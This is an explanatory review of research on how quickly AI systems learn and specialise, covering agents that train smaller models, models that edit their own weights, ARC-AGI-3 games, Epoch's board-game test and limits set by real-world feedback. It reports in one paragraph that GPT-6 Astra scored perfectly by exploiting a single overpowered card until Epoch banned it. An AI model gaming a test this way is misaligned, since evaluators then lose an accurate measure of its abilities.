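Agents also differ in whether they get help from a stronger model. The rules allow an agent to download another model and use it as a teacher, as long as it submits the model it was told to train. When Gao and colleagues ran several agents themselves, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in 10 of its 28 runs and had the highest score, 36.36. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used one. Gao and colleagues describe using a teacher as a relatively simple way to raise the score, and it is also a sensible way to specialise when a suitable teacher exists.

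### Writing down what engineers know

The agents lacked practical experience as well as programming ability. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) noticed that strong agents made mistakes that practised engineers know to avoid, such as putting training examples in the wrong chat format. The researchers packaged engineers' working habits as a set of tools and instructions. The agent has to check how the test presents questions before preparing data, try a small training run before a large one, examine 15 randomly chosen answers after each evaluation, and log what it has tried.

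With these tools, GPT-5.4's PostTrainBench score rose from 23.21 to 26.94, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.13 to 19.58. Neither agent's weights changed. The weaker agent gained more, perhaps because the instructions supplied judgement that the stronger one already had.

Yu and colleagues then tested the system with different parts removed, using GPT-5.4 to train Qwen3-4B. The full system scored 32.6. It scored 29.1 without the data tools, 24.1 without the log and planning, 24.0 without the evaluation tools, and 20.2 without the training tools. An agent with no special tools scored 26.7, higher than three of the four partial systems. This may be because the tools depend on each other, but some of the difference could be chance, since when Rank and colleagues tested agents repeatedly, an agent's average score typically varied by about two to four points. The process was still inefficient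 even with the full system. According to the records, GPT-5.4 went from training to evaluation 111 times and kept only seven improvements.

The gains offer some support for Hanson's view that expertise consists of many separately learned pieces. Training models is a profession, and here a written collection of its practical rules improved an agent that had already read most of what people have published on the subject. But once somebody had written the rules down, every copy of every agent could use them immediately.

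### Training the trainer

Instructions help only while an agent has them in its input. Gao and colleagues wanted to put the same ability into a model's weights, which required many tasks for the model to practise on. They searched three years of papers from seven research conferences, along with an existing platform of AI tests, and found 547 candidate tasks. AI agents located the data and rebuilt the scoring programs. Gao and colleagues then removed tasks that would not run, gave unstable results or failed to separate strong models from weak ones, which left 281 tasks in ten fields. They called the collection RSI-Dojo, after "recursive self-improvement".

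Stronger AI models then attempted the tasks in sessions of up to five hours. Gao and colleagues discarded sessions that failed to improve the target model, as well as those in which the agent showed bad habits, such as trying one recipe after another without looking at any wrong answers. They divided the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 training trajectories, which are records of what an agent did and what happened in response. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, to imitate these records.

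Fine-tuning raised the model's PostTrainBench score from 13.08 to 29.95, compared with 27.80 for GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. A smaller model with nine billion weights improved from 7.72 to 16.46. Much of the larger model's gain came from reliability. Before fine-tuning, it completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations and improved the model it was training in 11. Afterwards, it completed at least one run in all 28 and improved the model in 26.

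Filtering the sessions by both behaviour and result worked better than using either filter alone. Gao and colleagues compared the filters on a shorter version of the benchmark, with 12 combinations and five hours for each, where the score is the average share of the gap closed. The model scored 53.29 with both filters, 30.66 with only the behaviour filter and 26.13 with only the result filter. Without the behaviour filter, the model can learn bad habits from sessions that succeeded by luck, and without the result filter it can learn to imitate tidy sessions that achieved nothing.

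The results varied widely by subject. On the shorter benchmark, the model closed 95% of the gap in function calling, 69% in school arithmetic, 49% in programming and none of it in competition mathematics. RSI-Dojo contains many hard mathematics tasks, but the stronger agents seldom improved a model on them, so the filter removed nearly all those sessions. The model learned by imitating those agents, so it had few examples of the tasks they found hard.

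The process probably needed more computing power than a small developer has available, but not an extraordinary amount. Gao and colleagues kept 56% of the sessions in a sample. At that rate, 324 good sessions would take about 580 attempts. If each attempt used one chip for the full five hours, the total would be about 2,900 chip-hours, or four months on a single chip. But the attempts did not depend on each other, so a laboratory with 580 chips could have finished them all in five hours. Building the tasks and finding out which habits to filter would have taken longer, and people did much of that work.

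Gao and colleagues write that they "do not close the loop", meaning that they did not have the improved model train its own successor. The model became better at training small models, but this does not show whether it could produce a better version of itself.

### Teaching a smaller model is not the same as learning

In nearly all of these experiments, one model trains another, much smaller one. The models trained in PostTrainBench have at most four billion weights, and the agents that do well on it are all far stronger. The tests cover subjects in which the agent is already better than the model it trains. For instance, when Opus 4.5 trained a model to give health advice, it made up some patients' questions and wrote suitable answers itself.

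An agent trying to acquire a skill it lacked would not have that advantage. If it is poor at synthetic chemistry, it can't write reliable chemistry lessons and may not notice errors in its training data. It would need good records, a working scoring system or another expert. PostTrainBench agents usually have the first two, because people have already published large sets of exercises in mathematics, programming and function calling, and every run includes a program that marks the answers. In terms of the earlier formula, people have done most of the preparation before the ten hours begin.

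Model size is a further obstacle. One H100 can train a model with four billion weights in a few hours, but training the strongest models would require many chips, and the agent would need access to its own weights. Each failed attempt would also use much more compute than it would on a small model. Low-rank adaptation would reduce the compute needed, but it makes only limited changes to the model.

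The existing results are still relevant to risk, because training a small specialist to use as a tool is close to what PostTrainBench measures. The specialist would have to be good enough for the job, and the agent would have to be able to tell that it was.

### Models that change their own weights

A few experiments do have a model help to train itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, in which a model receives new information or a new kind of task and writes a "self-edit". A self-edit contains training material, for example the same information restated in several ways, and it can include settings for the training. The procedure then works as follows:

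1. Ordinary fine-tuning applies the self-edit to the model's weights.
2. The updated model takes a test.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of self-edit that led to high scores more probable.

The model thus practises writing lessons for itself, and what it learns from them stays in its weights. But each trial takes a lot of computation, because scoring one self-edit requires a training run and a test. People also designed the procedure that updates the weights. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains, a self-edit could in principle be any program for improving the system, but SEAL's self-edits only supply data and settings to this fixed procedure. The model therefore chooses much of its study material but has little control over how it learns from it, which falls short of Yang's condition that a self-improving system should determine its own learning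 method.

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights as data it could read and change with Python code (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). They also gave it marked answers to practice mathematics problems and let it run up to 20 batches of tests on itself. The software blocked every standard training method, so the model had to decide for itself which weights to change.

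In one session, the model found that about 80% of its answers ran out of space before they finished, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction in which the two differed. Its first edits, in a late layer of the network, made the results worse. It then weakened the difference by 5% in an early layer, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

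Fan and colleagues later added a check on separate practice problems before the model submitted or withdrew an edit. In the eight sessions they report with this check, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best submitted edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. The sessions with the largest gains each took a few hours on one chip.

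Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so no edit built on an earlier one. The gains were 0.5 points in the first session, 4.0 in the second and 6.6 in the eighth, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) and Fan and colleagues' own figures. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the sessions, but this was less like steady self-improvement than it sounds. If the eighth session had come first, a later edit would have made the model in use worse.

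The improvement also came more from getting the model to finish its answers than from making it better at mathematics. In one example, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. The best edit changed a single kind of setting by the same amount throughout the network, and the model then finished more of its answers. This is an unusual form of elicitation, since the model could already solve the problems it had been failing to finish.

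Fan and colleagues also replaced a small block of weights in a copy of the model with random noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The intact model examined the copy, found a matrix whose largest weight was 1,397 times its typical weight, and capped the extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had also needlessly capped values in 19 healthy matrices. When Fan and colleagues applied only the model's change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%.

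Smaller models from the same family could not do any of this. The version with two billion weights made no edits, and those with four and nine billion added random noise to their weights and stopped working. The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, succeeded mainly because it ran sensible experiments and abandoned edits that failed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are far more capable at planning and testing code, so they might well do better.

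In a related experiment at MIT, which The Rio Times also describes, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%, largely by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly. Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that seldom repeats itself. These results suggest a limit to direct editing. Changing very few weights can remove a fault that hides a skill, but adding a domain's worth of missing knowledge would mean finding the right values for a great many weights at once, and training on examples is still the method that works for that.

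## How much experience does an AI need to learn something new?

An AI can specialise quickly by training on examples only if it needs fairly few of them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, AlphaZero's 44 million practice games count against it, however well it plays chess.

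### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests around this definition. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas people grasp without schooling, such as that objects persist and that unsupported things fall. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

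The score for each level compares the AI's moves with those of the median person who completed it:

**level score = (human's actions ÷ AI's actions)²**

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an AI matches the human on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes 20 actions on level 3 where the human took 10, and never finishes level 4. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the weights add up to 15, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to AI actions heavily penalises blind trial and error, because an AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores only 1% for that level.

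An AI can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. A high score therefore means it needed little experience of the game, but it may have used a lot of time and computing power.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on 458 members of the public. The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning at least two people finished each one. In the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. The baseline for each level excludes everyone who got stuck on that level, so it is more demanding than an average person's performance.

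### From under 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. If the games had five levels each, an AI that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a human, would have scored about 6.7%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved and set to maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models work out a game's rules, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.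 ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it became able to finish the games.

Astra kept unusually compact notes, inventing a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then modelled how the patrols moved.

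Other developers soon caught up. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some models remained far behind. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the foundation's original puzzles, which show a few worked examples and require no exploration, but only 5.8% on the games.

These results are the best evidence so far that an AI can learn something unfamiliar from no more experience than a person needs. But each game gave it little to learn. The designers wanted people to be able to finish each one in about 20 minutes, and the rules and goals never change. ARC Prize itself notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while human players were paid roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

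It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the games were to the models. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that work. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used those tests' number code for colours although the prompt didn't mention it. The scored games in ARC-AGI-3 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful. But if a model has practised on many other grid games, it has gained some of the experience it needs in training rather than during the test.

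### Practice at a longer game

Epoch AI tested whether models improve at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. A player could complete up to 21 objectives, and the part Epoch used takes an experienced person two to four hours to play once. Each model received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played 10 or 30 times. It could take notes, and only the last fifth of its playthroughs counted.

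Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models' scores stayed flat as they practised. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than models from the year before, but only because they started higher. They kept making the same mistakes. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and a player making random moves loses 3.5, while both models lost 2.1. The models also experimented little. Epoch counted 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games.

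Epoch later found a better way to separate learning from a high starting level. It gave some copies of a model ten playthroughs, eight of them for practice. Other copies got only two and were told to score as high as possible immediately. A high starting level raises scores in both conditions, so the difference between the scores measures how much the model gained from practice.

In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models tested in July completed about as many objectives with practice as without, or fewer. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The newest models start with higher scores and also improve across playthroughs.

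The models' improvement is still modest. Over eight practice playthroughs, which would take a person 16 to 32 hours, they gain two or three objectives, about a tenth of the total. Extending the run to 18 playthroughs made little difference, so the models seem to do most of their learning fairly early. Even so, the leading models now beat the median of the 13 people in Epoch's human study and occasionally match the best.

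Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how much it could do, and the best human player had relied on it too. Epoch then banned the card because it let players skip much of what the test was meant to measure. Still, discovering that one rule makes the others unimportant is a form of learning, and outside games it may be the form that matters most for judging what an AI could do.

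### Learning over a working day

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) covers a wider range of work, with 134 tasks in areas such as scientific analysis, software engineering and professional documents. The tasks took human experts an average of 57 hours each. An AI agent worked on each task for 12 hours, testing its ideas and submitting versions for grading as it went.

An agent's best score could rise during the day through luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good result. To check this, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, both in uninterrupted 12-hour runs and in sets of six two-hour attempts. Each two-hour attempt started from scratch, and only the best of the six counted. The uninterrupted runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, compared with 36.1 for the separate attempts. Learning explains only part of this seven-point lead, because an agent that keeps its files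 also avoids redoing finished work.

Averaged over many tasks, scores followed a smooth curve:

**score after t hours = ceiling ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ t)^β)**

The midpoint is the time an agent takes to reach half its ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. For example, if the ceiling were 60, the midpoint two hours and β 1, an agent would score 30 after two hours, 40 after four, 48 after eight and 53 after sixteen. Each doubling of time adds less than the one before. Opus 4.8 actually scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

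Progress on a single task was much less steady. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, which rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump came after feedback on each part of its answer showed that one part accounted for most of the remaining error.

EdgeBench also compares generations of models on 18 tasks where their first attempts were about equally good. The number of points a model gained in two hours grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. EdgeBench estimates that this learning speed doubles roughly every three months, which would be a 16-fold increase in a year. Scores stop at 100, so such growth can't continue for long. Newer models may also know more about the subjects in ways that a first attempt doesn't reveal, so some of the apparent learning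 could be elicitation of existing knowledge.

### Two hundred million words

Agents that learn a game in a few dozen moves have already had a vast amount of training. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel compared that training with a human upbringing in the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

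The ratio depends heavily on which figures are used. The table includes Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The last column uses 100 billion tokens for everything a child sees, hears and feels, which is within Patel's range for all the senses together.

| Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million words | Multiple of 100 billion tokens from all the senses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 | 100 |
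| 36 trillion | 180,000 | 360 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 trillion | 1.5 million | 3,000 |

Patel describes the gap as close to a million-fold, which is true only for the larger training sets. He doubts that sensory input explains it, because people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. A deaf person relying on signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. These cases are a good argument against the largest estimates of what the senses contribute, though a blind child still learns a great deal from touch, sound and movement.

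A common reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for us. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome would fit in less than one gigabyte.) The genome is therefore too small to encode anything like a trained network, but it could still specify a very good learning procedure, along with drives such as curiosity that lead a child to useful experience. Patel thinks evolution did supply something of this kind, and Byrnes uses the gap as part of his case that a better learning algorithm remains to be discovered.

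The brain's size might help as well. It has around 100 trillion connections, against perhaps five trillion weights in a leading model by Patel's estimate, and larger networks learn more from each token. Researchers at DeepMind measured this effect in 2022 with a family of models that included one called Chinchilla. They found that a model's error in predicting text fits this formula, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants:

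**error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28**

When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the size term in the formula is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. This would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. If the formula holds that far beyond the models DeepMind tested, increasing model size alone can't close even a hundredfold gap.

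### What counts as a fair comparison

To predict how fast an AI could specialise, it is more useful to know how much new experience a language model needs after pre-training than how much training data it has used in total. Similarly, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after 16 years of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

People also depend heavily on what they already know. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, enemies and other objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise them. The time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Much of the apparent speed of human learning therefore comes from earlier learning. The same is true of *s1*, which took 26 minutes to improve a model that already knew a lot of mathematics.

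Patel argues that the gap remains. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but developers hire hundreds of experts or more for each skill they want a model to have. The experts write sample answers and marking guides for jobs as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. Companies that supply this material already earn billions of dollars a year.

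This point applies more strongly to changing a model's weights than to in-context learning. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game, so by this measure AI has caught up with people in some small domains. Developers still pay for so much expert work because many skills are too large to fit in a manual or depend on judgement that nobody has written down. To learn such a skill in a week, an AI would need someone to supply that material or a place to practise repeatedly.

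A learner can sometimes make up for scarce experience with extra computation. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns Atari video games from scratch with only about two hours of play in each. It builds a model of the game, uses it to plan ahead, and learns repeatedly from its past moves. It beat the human reference score in 15 of 26 games, but did very badly in several that require long exploration. Extra computation could also help in domains where real trials are slow or expensive, as long as the learner's model of the domain is accurate enough to practise in.

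Patel also accepts that inefficient learning can be worth paying for, because only one copy has to learn. If a developer spends $100 million teaching a model a skill and people use the skill a billion times, the cost is ten cents per use. This explains why developers tolerate the gap, but it doesn't shorten the first round of learning, which has to happen before any copy can use the skill.

### Why new training damages old skills

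An AI that specialises repeatedly has to keep what it learned before, but training a neural network only on new material can make it lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a small network that had learned to add one to a number lost that ability while learning to add two.

Training a network on something new can make it forget what it learned before, and a network with two weights is enough to show how. Suppose the network multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. Both weights are 1, and it has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network gets the new case right, but its answer for (1, 1) is now 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

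The network could have stored both facts. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, it would answer 3 to the new case and 2 to the old one. Training on the two cases together would find these weights, but training on the new case alone leaves w₂ unchanged. This is why developers mix old material into new training. This works, but it adds computation and requires them to keep the old material or something like it.

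The brain seems to protect old memories from new learning by dividing the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the cortex changes more gradually, as Transformer explains. Google's Titans design uses a similar idea, with a small memory module that updates its own weights in response to surprising input while the main network stays fixed. It is less clear how well such designs work in the largest models, and some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more.

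### Can notes and long inputs replace continual learning?

At the start of 2026, opinion was divided on how hard continual learning would be to achieve. Patel had called the lack of it a "huge huge problem", and Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it would be easier than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within the year. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that developers could get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale up their systems.

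Results since then have mostly supported Lambert for tasks that last hours or days. Models improved on ARC-AGI-3 and in Epoch's board game without any change to their weights during the test. An outside audit of the board-game test concluded that the only plausible ways for the models to learn in it were writing notes and compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary once the input fills up.

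How a system stores its experience can matter more than how much it reasons. When Astra had only its own notes on ARC-AGI-3, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. When the software kept its earlier reasoning and compacted it as needed, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. OpenAI had already complained that the official score for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8%, was too low. It said the model could beat Opus 5's 30.2% with a newer interface and two extra settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to every customer and OpenAI had not designed them for the test.

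Longer inputs help, but not always, because a long record can also distract a model. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, increasing Opus 4.8's context window from 200,000 tokens to a million raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. It could save files in both cases, so the files did not fully replace a long input. In Epoch's board game, however, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software kept its input shorter by summarising its history sooner, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

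Newer models are better at finding things in such records. On an OpenAI test that hides eight items in a long text, Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million, as the software developer Simon Willison notes. But finding a fact is easier than deciding which lessons to keep. The audit found that agents in the board game left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch did not make the agents tidy their notes because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. It has since seen more capable models take better notes.

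The size of the context window also limits how much raw experience an agent can keep. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about four million words in a working year, which would fit into a few of today's largest context windows. But agents produce far more text as they work. In Epoch's test, models reached the 250,000-token limit several times in a single playthrough, so ten playthroughs of a game that takes a person a few hours generate millions of tokens. An agent doing a job for a year would have to discard nearly all of its raw experience and rely on its summaries.

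Researchers have only begun to test learning over such periods. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how agents learn from experience over long stretches of work, and *Continual-ARC* (2026) is meant to measure skill acquisition over a working lifetime. For now, notes and long inputs look like a good substitute for continual learning when a skill can be put into words and learned in hours or days. They are much less proven for expertise that a person builds over years of varied cases.

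Developers can also make lessons permanent by including them in the next version's training, though this is slower. OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, so the delay might be short. An agent working without its developer's help would have to rely on its notes or find a way to train a copy of itself.

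## What slows learning when feedback comes from the outside world?

AI systems have learned fastest on games and proof checkers that respond within seconds. In much other work, feedback is slower or vaguer. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a treatment worked, and an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Psychologists have long studied how such differences in feedback affect human experts. Much of what they found should apply to machines too, because it concerns the work rather than the person doing it.

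### Where experience makes people experts

Some psychologists used to describe experts as highly skilled, while others found their judgement full of errors. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had studied different professions. Experienced astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and judges of livestock, soil and grain performed well, but stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts with experience performed poorly.

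Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because one profession can contain very different tasks. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. An AI's progress in a profession could be just as uneven, with some tasks taking days to learn and others years.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to explain the same pattern. Klein had spent a career studying good intuition in people such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent one studying errors of judgement. They expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for real skill:

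- The environment is regular, meaning that something the learner can observe predicts what will happen.
- The learner gets enough practice to pick up those regularities, with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good play reliably wins more money over time.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units work under both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they relied on, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. In a study lasting about 15 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained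 newspaper readers did.

Later research supports both conditions. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler conclude that expertise depends on immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task. A 2014 analysis of many earlier studies, which Sotala cites, found that practice contributed more to performance in more predictable activities.

### Why machines face the same conditions

If nothing a learner can observe is related to the outcome, more calculation won't help it predict that outcome. If the learner never finds out what happened, it can't tell which of its guesses were right. Both problems come from missing information, so faster chips don't solve them.

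Unclear feedback also increases the amount of practice a learner needs. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for how many attempts it takes to find out which of two methods works better, where p is the average success rate and d is the difference between the methods:

**attempts with each method ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

If one method succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, it takes about 1,600 attempts with each to tell reliably which is better. A program that plays thousands of games at once can make that many attempts in minutes, but a campaign manager comparing two strategies for winning national elections would need thousands of years.

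Machines can still do better than people with the same poor feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the rest showed no difference. In another study, researchers built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula treats identical cases identically, without the inconsistency that tiredness causes in people.

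The formulas were still often wrong because the outcomes in most of the tasks were hard to predict. But an AI counts as an expert if it matches human professionals, which is a low standard in such domains. With good records, it might surpass them quickly and still be unreliable.

Feedback can also be quick, clear and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. An AI that acts on its own predictions could mislead itself in the same way, and could harm far more people before anyone noticed.

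An AI that thinks faster doesn't get information from the outside world any sooner. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not. The agent can think more before each decision, but it gets less new information for each hour of its own thought. To a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a person's, a one-day experiment would seem to take almost three years.

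### Learning from records instead

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard used a similar point to argue against rapid learning. According to Sotala, Hibbard argued that an AI would have to learn over a long period because knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time.

Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that an AI could also get feedback from recorded material. Chess students get feedback without playing anyone by predicting grandmasters' moves. An AI could do the same with emails, forums and videos, predicting what each person will say next and checking immediately. The only delays would be for downloads and processing. Sotala points out that fairly crude programs could already judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could.

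Pre-training language models has since shown how much this kind of learning can achieve, so Hibbard's objection fails for anything that people have already found out and written down. The objection is stronger where the records are incomplete. Before researchers interviewed the nurses, an AI could not have learned by reading the unpublished signs they used to recognize infection.

Records also show what happened after the action someone took, but not what would have happened after a different one. If patients who received a drug died more often, the drug may have harmed them, or doctors may have given it to the sickest people. An experiment can separate these explanations, but more records of the same kind often can't. A model trained on the typhoid physician's notes would learn that his predictions were excellent but couldn't learn why from the notes.

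Sotala accepts that a computer needs outside data to correct its mistakes about people. It can simulate chess perfectly, but its simulation of people is only as accurate as its current model of them. Existing recordings can supply much of that data, but they contain less about how people respond to an AI that tries something no human has tried.

### Checking a result and repeating the practice

Many developers hope to avoid the outside world by training AI on large numbers of tasks that a computer can mark. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that for this to work, the domain must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the AI can practise the same task from the same starting point. Programming has both properties. A developer can give 1,000 agents identical copies of an unfinished program and see which complete it.

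Patel's main example of a domain where results are easy to check but attempts are hard to repeat is computer use, in which an AI operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop, but if 1,000 agents practised on Amazon's real checkout page, Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this partly explains why AI has improved more slowly at computer use than at programming, and also cites a shortage of good training data and the amount of context that video takes up.

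Patel's remedy is to build copies of common websites and programs. Developers can reset a copy after every attempt, and any orders the AI places there aren't real. He considered copying too laborious to do on a large scale, but expected rapid progress once AI could write accurate copies itself.

### Practising on copied software

AI can now do much of that work. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), GPT-5.2 rebuilt real sites from screenshots, writing and correcting the code until each copy ran reliably. For *Fara-1.5* (2026), a coding agent built copies with human help, and each copy usually needed three to five rounds of corrections. For *CUA-Gym* (2026), AI agents built 94 mock web applications without manual work.

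The number of practice environments has grown quickly. *MintAct* (2026) describes training on about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 generated environments, with many attempts running at once. Copies of real software are imperfect, however. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average task pass rate of 91.5% across 182 generated applications. According to *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), early mock sites often left out controls that an agent needs for multi-step tasks. *WebHarbor* (2026) still relies on people to check whether each copy looks and works like the original.

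Scores at computer use have risen too. OSWorld-Verified tests fairly short tasks on a desktop computer, and people score 72.4% on it, according to the AI news site gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that the best single model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 86.0% by August 2026.

Longer tasks remain harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests complete office jobs that involve several programs, such as submitting an expense claim. Half of its 108 tasks take people more than about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores give credit for partly finished tasks. The results tracker Steel lists a best full-completion rate of only 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, or 41.7% counting a run in which Anthropic changed some tasks and the marking.

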